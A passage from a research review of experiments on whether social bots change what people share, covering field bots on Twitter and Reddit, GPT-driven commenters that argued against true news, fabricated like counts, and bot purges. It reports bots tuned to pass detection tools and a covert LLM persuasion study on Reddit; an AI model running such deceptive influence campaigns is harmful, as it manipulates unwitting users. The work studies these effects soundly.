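No one outside Twitter could tell which tweets a user had actually seen, so both models assume that a user sees any given tweet with probability q. In the simple model, ρ is the chance that one seen tweet leads to a repost. After k seen tweets, the chance of a repost is

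P(repost after k tweets) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

because (1 − ρ)^k is the chance that all k tweets fail. If the bots a user follows have posted N tweets in total, each one is both seen and acted on with probability ρq, which gives

P(repost after N tweets sent) = 1 − (1 − ρq)^N

It makes no difference in this model which bots sent the tweets. In the complex model it does. If bot i has posted aᵢ tweets, the user sees at least one of them with probability

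pᵢ = 1 − (1 − q)^aᵢ

From these probabilities one can work out P(κ), the chance that the user has seen tweets from exactly κ different bots, by adding up every combination in which κ bots get through and the others don't. The chance of a repost after hearing from κ bots follows an S-shaped curve:

R(κ) = ρₗ + (ρₕ − ρₗ) / (1 + e^(−w(κ − κ₀)))

- ρₗ is the lowest chance of a repost and ρₕ the highest.
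- κ₀ is the threshold, the number of sources at which the curve is halfway up.
- w sets how sharply the chance rises around the threshold.

The overall chance of a repost is the sum of P(κ) × R(κ) over every κ from one upwards.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a user has a 20% chance of seeing any given tweet (q = 0.2). Ana follows one bot that posts a hashtag four times, and Ben follows four bots that post it once each. If the chance of reposting after seeing a tweet is 5% (ρ = 0.05), simple contagion gives both of them a 3.9% chance of reposting. Complex contagion with a floor of 1%, a ceiling of 20%, a threshold of three sources and a steepness w of 2 gives Ana 0.8% and Ben 1.3%. Ben's advantage is modest because he sees tweets from three or more of his bots less than 3% of the time. An operator who expected complex contagion would therefore want each user to follow many bots that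 all post often.

To choose between the models, Mønsted and colleagues fitted both to the reposts and compared them on the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln(L) + m ln(n)

Here L is the probability of the observed data under the model, m is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. The second term penalizes models with more parameters, and the complex model has four (ρₗ, ρₕ, w and κ₀) while the simple model has only ρ. Since q is unknown, the researchers repeated the comparison across its whole range, with 1,000 simulations each time. Complex contagion scored better at every value of q, and the average gap was well above the 10 points conventionally taken as very strong evidence. The gap was smallest when q was below 0.1 and largest around 0.5.

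The evidence for complex contagion is weaker than those scores suggest, mainly because the researchers did not randomly assign how many bots each user followed. Someone who follows back five strangers may be keener on Twitter, and quicker to repost, than someone who follows back one. Using new hashtags rules out earlier exposure but does not remove that difference. Mønsted and colleagues point out that bots also tend to follow back. They removed obvious spam accounts, but some of the reposts they counted as human may have come from bots run by other people.

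The comparison also changed two things at once, since the complex model counts sources instead of tweets and has a threshold. The researchers could have separated the two by testing a third model, in which every new source adds the same independent chance of a repost, but they didn't. The simple model predicted too few reposts after a small number of exposures and too many after a large number. If repeat tweets from the same bot counted for less than its first, they would produce that pattern with or without a threshold. The two BIC scores also rest on differently grouped data, by number of tweets for the simple model and by number of bots for the complex one, whereas BIC is meant to compare models of the same data.

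The experiment gives good evidence that bots can start some sharing, and reasonable evidence that the number of sources predicts sharing better than the number of tweets does. The evidence for a threshold is weaker.

### Rebukes for abusive posts

Other experiments tried to reduce certain kinds of posts. For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) selected white men on Twitter who had aimed a racial slur at another user and regularly used offensive language. He assigned each man either to a control group or to receive a single tweet, from one of four kinds of account, rebuking him for hurting real people. The accounts appeared to belong to white or Black men. According to Atlanta Black Star, some had 500 to 550 followers and the others had 10.

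Quartz's *Racist tweeters can be convinced to stop spreading hate* puts the sample in Munger's experiment at 231 accounts. It also reports that he logged in and sent the replies himself. He calls the accounts he used bots, but strictly speaking, the experiment tested fake identities run by a person.

Overall, only the white senders with many followers had an effect. Munger estimates that the 50 men they rebuked used the slur 186 fewer times over the following month, or about 3.7 fewer uses each. More than half of that reduction came in the first week, when the drop was 0.3 uses a day per man. The reduction appeared only among anonymous users, whom he had expected to respond least. Among men who gave a name or a photo, those rebuked by a Black account with few followers used the slur more.

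Munger registered his hypotheses in May 2015, before he collected data, so he could not have chosen his predictions to fit the results. He predicted that white senders with many followers would do best, and they did. He also predicted moderate effects in two other groups, but these effects did not appear. The results by anonymity come from very few people, since each of the five groups had only about 50 men before he divided them by anonymity.

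A much larger test on Reddit found little effect. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, used a classifier to find 26,298 users who posted personal insults between November 2019 and April 2020. They assigned 2,955 of these users to receive one automated reply, drawn at random from 35 messages. The messages followed seven strategies, including apologizing, scolding, expressing appreciation and posting a calming meme.

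In the following week, users in the control group posted an average of 1.14 insults, and the averages in the seven treated groups ranged from 1.17 to 1.28. The replies did not affect whether a user insulted anyone again (odds ratio 1.013, where 1 means no difference) or, overall, the percentage of a user's comments that were insults.

Hemphill and colleagues found that treated users who had often insulted people before posted fewer insults than their history predicted. According to their model's coefficients, users who got a reply posted fewer insults than comparable users in the control group if more than about 5% of their earlier comments were insults, and more if the share was lower. The abstract gives a more optimistic summary, that automated replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults and that appreciation worked best. Yet appreciative replies raised the odds that a user with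 no recent insults would post another one. The study tested seven strategies and measured insults in three ways, so some strategy would look effective by chance alone.

The Reddit test differed from Munger's because its accounts had random usernames that revealed no race, and nothing marked them as high in status. The Reddit replies therefore lacked signals that may have influenced the men on Twitter.

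### Opposing views, news accounts and awards

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018) reports the best-known experiment with political bots. Bail and colleagues surveyed about 1,650 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly. In October 2017 they offered a random part of the sample money to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians, media organizations and opinion leaders on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot gave more conservative answers afterwards, while Democrats who followed the conservative bot moved slightly to the left, by an amount that could be due to chance. The result is often cited as a sign that exposure to opposing views can backfire. The outcome was survey answers about policy, so the study cannot show whether participants changed what they reposted.

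Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models*, did measure reposting, and on a much larger scale. Between January 19 and February 3, 2023, 28 bots replied to Americans who tweeted about sports, entertainment or lifestyle. Each reply combined a short comment on the user's tweet, written by OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, with scripted text that urged the user to follow a reputable news organization and linked to a relevant section of its website. The researchers randomly assigned 28,457 users to receive replies from bots with men's names and photos, replies from bots with women's names and photos, or no replies.

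Users who received at least one reply from a bot later followed more news accounts than the control group, by 0.75 accounts if the bot appeared to be a woman and 0.69 if it appeared to be a man. They had followed 14 on average beforehand. Users contacted by bots that appeared to be women also liked slightly more news posts, by 0.04 standard deviations. Neither kind of bot led people to repost more news, post more about politics or like more political posts. The increase in likes appeared only among users who already tweeted about politics.

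The evidence for the extra follows is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the bots had no effect, was 0.05, right at the usual cutoff. Askari and colleagues report in their preprint that they had full data for only 11,254 users because Twitter's data service returned incomplete lists of followed accounts. More than a third of the 28,457 users never tweeted during the experiment or never mentioned a relevant topic, so no bot could reply to them. To estimate the effect on users who did get a reply, the researchers reweighted them to resemble the control group on four account traits. This assumes, as matching does, that the two groups don't differ in other ways.

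The absence of an effect on reposting also needs careful interpretation, because reposts from news organizations made up only 0.4% of what these users posted before the experiment. Even if the bots had raised that share by a quarter, users would have made only one more news repost in every thousand posts.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested bots that gave something away, whereas Askari's bots made a request. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers' accounts sent Reddit awards, badges worth about a dollar, to people who had written posts or comments in 12 general-interest communities. Half of the awards came from an account that appeared to be human and half from one that introduced itself as a bot. The attached message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that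 the recipient had won a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine conditions, with 263 to 275 observations in each and 2,442 in total.

Awards did not make people more active in the next 12 hours, whoever appeared to send them. Recipients of a lottery award from a bot posted less often than the control group (p = 0.027), wrote fewer words (p = 0.009) and used a less positive tone (p = 0.037). The effect on posting was small. In random pairs of one such recipient and one control user, the recipient would maintain their activity better in about 45 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if the award had no effect.

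Chance could explain these results. Oda and colleagues compared eight kinds of award with the control group on nine measures, which makes 72 comparisons. If the awards had no effect, three or four comparisons would still fall below the 0.05 cutoff on average, and the researchers report four. They had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but published uncorrected values once the expected benefits failed to appear. Correcting for only the eight comparisons on a single measure would require a p-value below about 0.006 for the strongest result, and none of the four meets that. Three of the four do concern the bot lottery, but number of posts and number of words largely measure the same thing.

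Many recipients sent a thank-you message, and they were significantly more likely to do so when the award seemed to come from a person, so they had evidently noticed the bot's label.

### Why some bots got a response

Seven of these experiments measured what people did on a platform. They differ in too many ways for any single factor to explain the results, but some explanations fit better than others.

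| Experiment | How the bots reached users | Apparent identity | What the bots wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiello and colleagues | Visits to profiles, then messages | Empty profile | Add a named contact | About 6% of suggestions followed |
| Murthy and colleagues | Tweets from new accounts | Ordinary users | Attention for political tweets | No reposts or mentions |
| Mønsted and colleagues | About 25,000 followers | Bay Area residents | Repost new hashtags | Reposts, best predicted by number of bots |
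| Munger | Single replies | White or Black men | Stop using a slur | Fewer slurs in one group of four |
| Hemphill and colleagues | Single replies | Random usernames | Stop insulting people | No overall change |
| Askari and colleagues | Replies, at most one a day | Men or women, with researchers named in the profile | Follow a news account | About 0.7 more followed, no extra reposts |
| Oda and colleagues | Awards with a message | Apparent human or open bot | Keep contributing | No increase in activity |

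Reach explains the contrast between the two Twitter experiments that relied on people's feeds. Mønsted's bots had a large following before they promoted anything, while Murthy's had almost none. A bot that replies to users, visits their profiles or sends them awards doesn't need followers, because the platform notifies the recipient. But people can easily ignore notifications. Askari's bots sent 28,211 replies and received 241 answers, fewer than one per hundred.

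A follower count can also signal status. Only Munger varied it at random, and his rebukes worked only from accounts with hundreds of followers. He varied race at the same time, and a large following made no difference for accounts presented as Black.

Nobody has randomly varied the number of bots per user, although that number was the main explanation for the results in Mønsted's study. Most of the other experiments delivered one message from one account. If people respond mainly when they hear from several sources, those experiments tested bots under the conditions where they have the least influence.

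There is little evidence on whether bots work better when they pass as human. Oda's experiment is the only one that sent the same message from both an apparent human and an openly labeled bot. The label had a much clearer effect on how many people replied than on how much they posted. Askari's bots had realistic faces and names, but their profiles stated that university researchers operated them. It is not known how many users read that statement.

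The results fit the size of the request fairly well. Adding a contact or following a news account takes one click, and few other people notice. Reposting puts the content in front of the user's own followers under the user's name. Askari's bots asked people to follow accounts, and following increased slightly. The bots never asked anyone to repost, and reposting didn't change. Passing on Mønsted's hashtags carried little social risk, since hardly anyone would be embarrassed to thank San Francisco or recommend a flu shot. Sharing a nationalist slogan may be riskier, or less risky if all the user's friends are already posting it.

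Statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect, explains some of the null results. Suppose that 1% of users would repost a message without a bot and that a bot raises this by half, to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 7,700 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Oda's groups had around 270, enough to reliably detect only an increase from 1% to about 5%. Munger could find an effect with 50 men per group partly because he selected people who regularly used slurs, so their use had plenty of room to fall.

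If a bot campaign reached ten million people, a half-percentage-point increase in the share who repost would produce 50,000 extra reposts. A null result in a small experiment therefore rules out the idea that any contact with a bot produces a large change, but the bots may still have a smaller effect that an operator would pay for.

### Limits and ethics

The researchers' bots were few and polite, and the largest network had 39 accounts. Some experiments ran for many months, but most sent each user only one message or a handful and measured the response for a month at most. Real operations can keep up contact for much longer. Murthy and colleagues cite a study of 130 bots that tweeted about the Syrian civil war for 35 weeks and gained significant influence only in the last third of that time, so a two-week experiment would have missed it.

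The researchers' bots also posted mild content that promoted vaccination, reputable news and good manners. No researchers used a field experiment to spread nationalist propaganda or incite anger at a minority. People might repost propaganda or incitement more readily than a suggestion to high-five a stranger, or they might be more suspicious of it.

Much of this restraint is for ethical reasons. Murthy and colleagues knew that networks of hijacked accounts would probably have been more effective, but using them would have been illegal and against Twitter's rules. They suspect that the most effective bots may be the ones researchers can't study. Researchers can show people harsher comments on simulated feeds in the laboratory, and platforms can test their own bots, such as Weibo's comment bot, for longer, but neither approach reproduces a covert political campaign on a live platform.

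Most of these teams did not ask for consent, even for mild experiments, because users who know they are being studied may behave differently. Bail's participants at least agreed to follow an account and were paid. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on the design and ethics of such studies, describes bots that use some of their actions for the experiment and the rest to build an identity. Hemphill's team built its accounts' identities by hand, posting more ordinary comments from them than the software posted rebukes. Mønsted's team regularly ran its bots through a detection tool to make sure they passed as human. An ethics board at Indiana University had approved the protocol.

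Users don't always find these experiments harmless. On aNobii, several wrote that they felt watched or that lajello had violated their privacy, although it only visited pages that any member could see. After the contact suggestions, users founded one group to defend lajello, which attracted 102 members, and another to oppose it, which had 72. Others hoped to become popular too and created copycat accounts that silently visited profiles.

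Researchers have taken different precautions. Hemphill and colleagues kept their bots out of communities about mental health, sports, gaming and men's rights after a pilot suggested that the bots would be unwelcome there. In the experiment by Oda and colleagues, the same software sent awards from accounts that appeared human and from an open bot. The researchers screened out posts on sensitive topics. They also decided against a larger sample because they thought it wrong to keep deceiving people with an intervention that seemed to bring no benefit. They plan to reveal the experiment in a public Reddit post when the study is published, as they think that recipients contacted one by one would no longer remember the award.

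In a covert persuasion study on Reddit that came to light in 2025, University of Zurich researchers had LLM-driven bots argue with members of a debating forum without telling them they were talking to software. Oda and colleagues write that the abuse of language models has made Reddit less welcoming to bots. Reddit quietly hid the activity of two of their supposedly human accounts six months into their own experiment, but their other accounts were not disrupted.

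## Experiments with simulated feeds and fabricated engagement

Researchers who run bots on live platforms often can't tell which posts a user saw, and for ethical reasons they have to keep their bots polite. A simulated feed eases both problems. Researchers recruit volunteers online, show them posts on a page that looks like Facebook or Twitter, and randomly vary what appears around each post, such as the comments or the number of likes. Participants then press a share button that doesn't post anything, or rate how likely they would be to share the post. As in a field experiment, random assignment rules out homophily and targeting as explanations for differences in sharing.

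In *The (Mis)Information Game*, Butler, Lamont and colleagues (2023) introduced a free simulator that makes simulated feeds easy to build. Researchers use a spreadsheet to set each post's author, likes, shares and comments. Participants can't interact with one another, so the researchers have to invent all the social information.

### Language-model bots that contradict the news

In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) tested LLM-driven bots on 176 Americans recruited through Prolific, a paid research platform. Participants reviewed political news stories from a set of 17 real and 13 false ones. In a pilot study, people working alone judged most of these stories correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, which left room for other opinions to sway them.

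Below each story was a comment section, and the researchers presented everything in it as the work of earlier participants. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- The control group saw three comments that people had written in the pilot.
- The second group saw three human comments and three more by bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- The third group saw three human comments and three replies to them by the same kind of bot.

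The bots always argued against the truth, calling real stories fake and defending false ones. Participants first said whether each story was real or fake, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to share it on their own accounts. The paper reports 10 stories per person in one place and 12 in another, but its statistics imply 1,936 verdicts, or 11 per person.

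The table shows how much the two bot groups differed from the control group, in standard deviations. Truth discernment is the share of real stories a person called real minus the share of false stories they called real. Sharing discernment is the preference for sharing real stories over false ones.

| Outcome | Bot comments | Bot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of verdicts | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| Truth discernment | −0.61 | −0.73 |
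| Willingness to share real news | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| Willingness to share false news | No significant change | No significant change |
| Sharing discernment | −0.68 | −0.52 |

A drop of 0.44 means that if one rating were drawn at random from each group, the control group's would be higher about 62 times in 100. The effect sizes in the two discernment rows can't be compared with those in the other rows, because they are based on differences between people, while the others are based on differences between single answers, which vary more.

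The evidence that bots impaired judgement is stronger than the evidence about sharing. Lu and colleagues preregistered accuracy and truth discernment as outcomes, but not sharing. They also analysed the sharing ratings as if each came from a different person, although each participant gave several, and these may be similar because some people hardly ever share news. If one person's ratings of different stories correlate at 0.5, the effect of bot comments on sharing real news would still be statistically significant, but the effect of bot replies would not.

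The result for false news is also less clear than it looks, because it comes from 861 ratings. Under the same assumption, the experiment could reliably detect only an increase of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the drop for real news.

The bots reduced sharing of real stories without a comparable increase in sharing of false ones. If people simply shared what they believed, the two changes should have been about equal. Perhaps the bots were better at creating doubt than belief, but Lu and colleagues report accuracy only for all stories together, so this can't be checked from their figures. Open disagreement may also put people off sharing. In that case, bots that disputed a real story would have discouraged sharing both by casting doubt on it and by creating disagreement. Bots that supported a false story gave people a reason to believe it but also disagreed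 with any sceptical human commenters, and these two effects could have cancelled out.

Participants had also just judged whether the story was true, with money at stake. That probably made doubts about accuracy affect their answers about sharing more than they would on a real feed, where nobody asks users to judge accuracy first.

The experiment shows that a few contrary comments from apparent strangers can reduce people's willingness to share accurate news. It can't show whether it mattered that software wrote the comments, because no group saw three extra comments written by people.

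Bots significantly reduced accuracy only when a story's political slant conflicted with the participant's own views. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bots seemed more credible in those cases because they agreed with the participant's politics. That explanation fits real stories that favour the other side, which the bots called fake, but not false stories that favour the other side, which the bots defended.

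Human comments on a real platform had a different effect on public engagement. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised a post about environmental justice to about a million Facebook users in the United States in spring 2025. They randomly assigned users to see the post with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Real people had written the comments during an earlier campaign, and software hid new ones as they arrived.

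Opposing comments raised total reactions, comments and shares by 43%, while supportive comments had no detectable effect. The counts were small, with about 53 interactions among 264,000 users who saw no comments and 77 among 265,000 who saw opposing ones. Most of the extra interactions supported the post, so the critics may have prompted sympathizers to speak up, much as Argentine activists tweeted more when their opponents did. In a companion survey experiment with 3,868 people, opposing comments reduced donations to the organization behind the campaign by 7.2%. Hostile comments may therefore discourage many readers while provoking a few into responding. If so, a bot attack could increase visible engagement with its target while reducing support for it.

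### Fabricated likes and shares

*Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* (Avram, Micallef and colleagues, 2020) used Fakey, an online game, to test the effect of high like and share counts. Players scrolled through real news articles, half of them from unreliable sources, and each article showed a random combined count of likes and shares, up to a million. Between May 2018 and November 2019, about 8,600 players saw about 120,000 articles and chose whether to share, like, fact-check or skip each one.

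Players liked or shared articles from unreliable sources more often, and checked them less often, when the engagement number was higher. The rank correlations were 0.97 and −0.97, compared with 0.66 and −0.62 for mainstream articles. These correlations compare groups of articles with similar engagement numbers, and they measure how consistently the rates changed with the number, not by how much.

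Avram and colleagues argue that people treat a high engagement count as the judgment of many independent users. But players in their game earned points for sharing mainstream articles and checking the others, so their choices to share partly reflected what they thought would score. Every article also displayed a count, so the study had no data on how people behave without one.

In *How many others have shared this?*, Epstein, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared feeds with and without engagement counts. They asked 628 Americans to browse a mock feed of 120 posts as usual and indicate which ones they would consider sharing. Half of the design hid all counts, and the other half showed random ones, typically about 20 likes and a couple of shares.

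Their estimates imply that participants shared about 6.4% of true news posts and 5.4% of false ones when counts were hidden, and 7.4% and 4.8% when counts were displayed. Displaying counts barely changed how much people shared overall, but made them slightly more selective in favor of true posts.

Among participants who saw share counts, higher counts made them more likely to share a post, whether it was true or false. The fitted model gives a 5.4% chance of sharing a post that shows zero shares and 7.0% for one that shows nine. This difference matters more to someone buying fake engagement than the effect of displaying counts at all, because most platforms already display them and the buyer can only raise them.

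The model uses the logarithm of the share count, so going from 9 shares to 99 would have the same effect as going from 0 to 9. However, very few posts displayed more than 20 shares, so the experiment provides little evidence about posts with thousands of purchased shares. Displaying counts barely changed total sharing, so posts with high counts may have gained shares partly at the expense of posts with low ones.

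Epstein and colleagues dispute that engagement counts particularly help misinformation. They attribute the stronger pattern for unreliable articles in Fakey to the game's focus on fact-checking, which reminds players to think about accuracy. Both teams agree that people share a post more when its count is higher, which is the point that matters most for bots.

Other experiments give mixed results. In three experiments with 1,084 people, reported in *How might a dislike option affect how people evaluate and engage*, likes slightly raised people's intention to share a post and dislikes had no detectable effect on it. A 2023 review, *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, cites Buchanan's finding that signs of popularity did not affect willingness to share. A count with an explicit meaning may have a larger effect. In the 2024 experiments in *The Misleading count*, posts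 displayed how many users had marked them as misleading, and people were less likely to share false posts with higher counts, though this analysis was exploratory. If the effect is real, bots could presumably mark accurate posts as misleading to discourage people from sharing them.

It is also unclear whether popularity makes people believe a post. *Social Endorsement Influences the Continued Belief in Corrected Misinformation* (Butler, Ecker and Fay, 2022) found that the number of likes on false posts affected belief. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (Traberg, Harjani and colleagues, 2024) found no difference in belief between high and low counts among 7,788 people who rated false headlines, and both groups believed the headlines less than people who saw no counts. Like counts also didn't change what people thought the wider public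 believed.

Clearer signals of other people's opinions had more effect. In a separate experiment with 730 people, Traberg and colleagues showed the percentage of earlier participants who had supposedly believed each headline. People who saw high percentages gave the headlines an average reliability rating of 2.83, compared with 2.34 in the control group. Comments that implied belief raised the rating significantly only after the researchers excluded people who had failed an attention check.

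These findings are compatible if people treat likes as a sign that a post is interesting and comments as a sign that it is true. People might then share a popular post without finding it more believable. If so, bots could use inflated like counts to spread posts, but written comments would work better for changing what people believe.

### Beliefs about who is a bot

Participants in Lu's experiment had little reason to suspect bots. Lu and colleagues propose labelling text that a language model probably wrote, to make readers more cautious, but their experiment, unlike the Reddit award experiment, did not include an openly labelled bot.

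People on real platforms mostly have to guess which accounts are bots. *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), an October 2026 article in the Ukrainian outlet Texty, summarizes a 2023 Indiana University study in which participants struggled to tell genuine activity from artificial activity but overrated their ability to spot bots. They also overestimated how common bots are and thought other people were more easily influenced than they were themselves. People can't all be less easily influenced than others, so asking them whether bots have influenced them is a poor way to find out.

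The article also notes that a user can dismiss a political opponent's argument by calling the account a bot. This is only an illustration, and the article doesn't report how often partisans do it or whether they accuse opponents more than allies.

Readers' suspicion could reduce the influence of bots. In Traberg's experiments, other people's reactions changed a reader's judgement only when they also changed the reader's idea of what most people think. Comments that a reader attributes to bots should therefore have little influence, though none of these experiments tested this by telling some participants that the commenters were bots. A reader who mistakes many real people for bots will also discount their comments, and may miss a real shift in opinion.

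People sometimes share beliefs about bots, too. Texty describes a popular but unproven story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says the story supports a comforting belief that one's political opponents aren't real.

### From a mock feed to a real one

Answers in a mock feed are somewhat related to real behaviour. Butler and colleagues, who built the simulator, cite a correlation of 0.44 between how willing paid participants were to share particular false headlines and how much Twitter users actually shared them, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between headlines. Participants' answers can therefore partly predict which headlines will spread, but the correlation doesn't show whether a comment or like count changes real sharing as much as it changes those answers.

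Epstein's participants shared about 6% of the posts in their feed, while only 0.02% of Facebook users in Donati and Song's control group reacted to the post, commented on it or shared it. Some of this gap arises because the Facebook post was an advertisement and the mock feed mostly contained news, but an increase of one percentage point in a mock feed is not equivalent to the same increase on Facebook.

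Attention to the comments differs just as much. Lu's participants were told to review them carefully. Facebook users had to open the post to read any, and only about 3 in 1,000 did so even when it had comments. A bot's comment could therefore strongly discourage its readers from sharing and still barely change total sharing.

The sessions are also short. Butler and colleagues recorded a median session of 7.1 minutes in a test of their simulator with 201 people. Lu and colleagues rightly told participants at the end which stories were false, so their experiment can't show how long the doubts would have lasted.

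The same simulator test shows that people share more when they are trying to gain followers, which matters because the share button reaches nobody. Butler and colleagues told half of the participants to gain as many simulated followers as possible and the rest to behave as they normally would. The first group shared 26% of true claims and 21% of false ones, compared with 16% and 12% in the second group, but their belief in the claims was no higher. If the prospect of an audience can change sharing without changing belief, bots that follow users or like their posts might encourage them to share more. Experiments that vary only the numbers on other people's posts would miss that effect.

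Mock feeds also leave out real friends, who compete with bots for influence. Donati and Song cite earlier work in which people engaged more with an advertisement when they could see which of their friends had liked it. Experiments with mock feeds may therefore overstate how much a stranger's comment would influence people who could also see a friend's.

Butler, Prike and Ecker (2024) point out in *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* that most experiments on nudges against misinformation use equal numbers of true and false items, although real feeds typically contain fairly little misinformation. Lu's set of stories was also close to even. On a feed where most news is true, bots that cast doubt on accurate stories would have far more stories to target than they had in the experiment.

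## Natural experiments from platform changes and platform-run bots

Platforms sometimes change how many bots their users encounter, by deleting thousands of accounts in a day or by launching a bot of their own. The people affected have real accounts and real followers, unlike participants viewing a mock feed, and they do not choose when the change happens. Researchers can therefore compare how behaviour changed among users who were strongly affected and those who were barely affected.

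### Comparing two changes

Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. In a hypothetical example, a platform deletes a network of nationalist bots, and researchers then count the nationalist posts shared per 100 users in a week.

| Group | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the deleted bots | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| Followed none of them | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Sharing also fell among people who had followed none of the bots, perhaps because the news had moved on, so only the extra fall counts as an effect of the removal:

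effect = (15 − 18) − (9 − 10) = −2

The bots' followers shared far more from the start, but that does not bias the result, because the calculation uses only changes in sharing. Homophily would bias it only if people's leanings affected how quickly their sharing rose or fell.

This assumption, called parallel trends, is that sharing would have changed by the same amount in both groups if the platform had left the bots alone. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they check whether sharing in the two groups moved together in the weeks before the event. If it did, the assumption is more believable, though something else could still have affected the groups differently afterwards. The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of posts or the same percentage. If sharing would otherwise have fallen by 10% in each group, rather than by one post, the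 bots' followers would have gone from 18 posts to 16.2, and the removal would account for only 1.2 of the lost posts.

Users don't choose when a platform deletes bots, but the platform does, and its timing may coincide with other changes in what people share. If it deletes bots just after an election in which they were very active, the most committed nationalists may be losing interest at the same time, and their sharing would have dropped more than other people's even without the removal. A removal may also understate the bots' influence, because someone who picked up a slogan from a bot may go on repeating it after the bot is deleted.

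### Twitter's purge of July 2018

In July 2018 Twitter removed millions of accounts that it considered malicious bots. Castanho Silva and Proksch (2020), in *Fake It ‘Til You Make It*, used the purge to identify European politicians who had such accounts among their followers. They collected tweets by members of the national parliaments of all 28 countries then in the European Union. According to Wells's summary for the American Political Science Association, the sample contained about 1,900 members who had tweeted both between July 2 and 9 and between July 13 and 20. The researchers compared each member's last follower count before the purge with a count taken after it.

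The average fell by only 1.2%, from 35,022 followers to 34,604. The losses were concentrated among radical right politicians, especially those strongly hostile to the EU. Radical right members with at least 50,000 followers lost 5% on average. In weekly counts up to December, their followers dropped sharply on July 11, and it is hard to think of anything but the purge that would cause such a drop for one group of parties on one day.

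In 2022 Castanho Silva and Proksch corrected their description of the statistical model, which used random rather than fixed effects for party and country. Random effects require the extra assumption that whatever else distinguishes a party or country is unrelated to the traits under study. The correction matters little because the sudden drop in July is visible without the model.

The study shows which politicians had bot followers, but not whether those bots led any human to share the politicians' posts more. Castanho Silva and Proksch conclude that the radical right benefits more than other parties from malicious bots, and Wells describes the benefit as inflated popularity that attracts more followers and attention. That may be true, but the study measured neither the extra followers nor the attention. A reader would hardly notice a profile's follower count falling from 50,000 to 47,500.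 The drop also doesn't show who arranged for the bots. A politician's staff could have bought them, supporters could have run them, or the bots could have followed well-known nationalists to look like ordinary nationalist users.

Researchers could use the same event to study sharing by testing whether human reposts fell more for politicians who lost many followers than for those who lost few. They would have to count only reposts by accounts that remained after the purge, since the deleted bots may have been reposting too. They would also need reposts for the two groups to have been on parallel trends, which is doubtful when most of the politicians who lost many followers belong to one political family. X's removal of suspected Chinese bots in 2026 would raise the same difficulties.

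### The bots that reposted Nicolás Maduro

On October 31, 2013, Twitter unexpectedly closed thousands of accounts that automatically reposted Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Morales (2019), in *Perceived Popularity and Online Political Dissent*, analysed more than 200,000 tweets from the six months around that day. After the closure, the number of tweets mentioning Maduro rose by an estimated 33%, and critical tweets increased more than others. Likes on tweets by opposition leaders rose by 21% relative to likes on tweets by government leaders.

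Morales explains this with the spiral of silence, the idea that people who believe their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes it look even less popular. In his account, Maduro seemed to have less support without the bots, so his critics became more willing to speak. If so, the bots had been changing what people posted by keeping some of them quiet. Measuring only how often humans reposted Maduro would have missed this effect.

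The increase can't be a by-product of deleting the accounts, because removing automated reposts of Maduro would, if anything, lower the number of tweets that mention him. But the closure was embarrassing news about Maduro, and people may have been tweeting about the fake supporters rather than feeling freer to criticize him. Venezuela also held municipal elections on December 8, 2013, and campaigns produce tweets about presidents. The result for likes is less vulnerable to this second problem, because a campaign that made everyone more active would affect both sides, but it could still mislead if opinion was shifting towards the opposition for other reasons.

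*Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*, a preliminary study, found that less than 10% of reposts of prominent Venezuelan politicians came from platforms associated with bots, and that the radical opposition used the most active bots. If bots supplied a similar share of Maduro's reposts in 2013, the large effect of losing them is surprising. But the figure covers politicians in general, and thousands of accounts devoted to Maduro could have supplied a far larger share of his reposts.

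Among studies of bot removals, Morales provides the most direct evidence that bots affected human political expression, but it covers one president and one removal date. Several removals on different dates would make coincidence a much less likely explanation.

### Weibo's CommentRobot

Weibo, by contrast, increased its users' exposure to bots by adding an LLM-driven one. CommentRobot comments on posts from its own account but does not follow, like or repost anything. Users can request a comment by tagging it, and it also comments uninvited. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) describes its remarks as ranging from heartwarming to surprisingly harsh. Global Voices' *Weibo introduces an AI ‘Comment Robot’ to boost engagement* (2024) reports that the bot replied "Good good good" to a user who wrote that they would be in their grave by the time anyone read the post.

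Gao, Zhang and Lysyakov (2025), in *Does Social Bot Help Socialize?*, studied about 64,000 users who tagged the bot for the first time in January 2024. The bot had limited capacity and answered only about 40% of these posts, so the researchers could compare users who got a comment with users who wanted one but didn't get it. INFORMS reports that posts the bot commented on went on to get 23% more comments and 11% more likes. Lysyakov adds that people often joined in with other people rather than responding to the bot.

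However, the bot did not choose posts at random. It was 26 to 37 percentage points less likely to answer other kinds of post, such as questions or accounts of the user's feelings, than posts that simply asked for a comment. It also favoured less active users. The effect remained when Gao and colleagues adjusted for the content of the post, the traits of the user, the date and the hour. It also remained when they compared different posts by the same user, which removes any fixed difference between popular and unpopular people.

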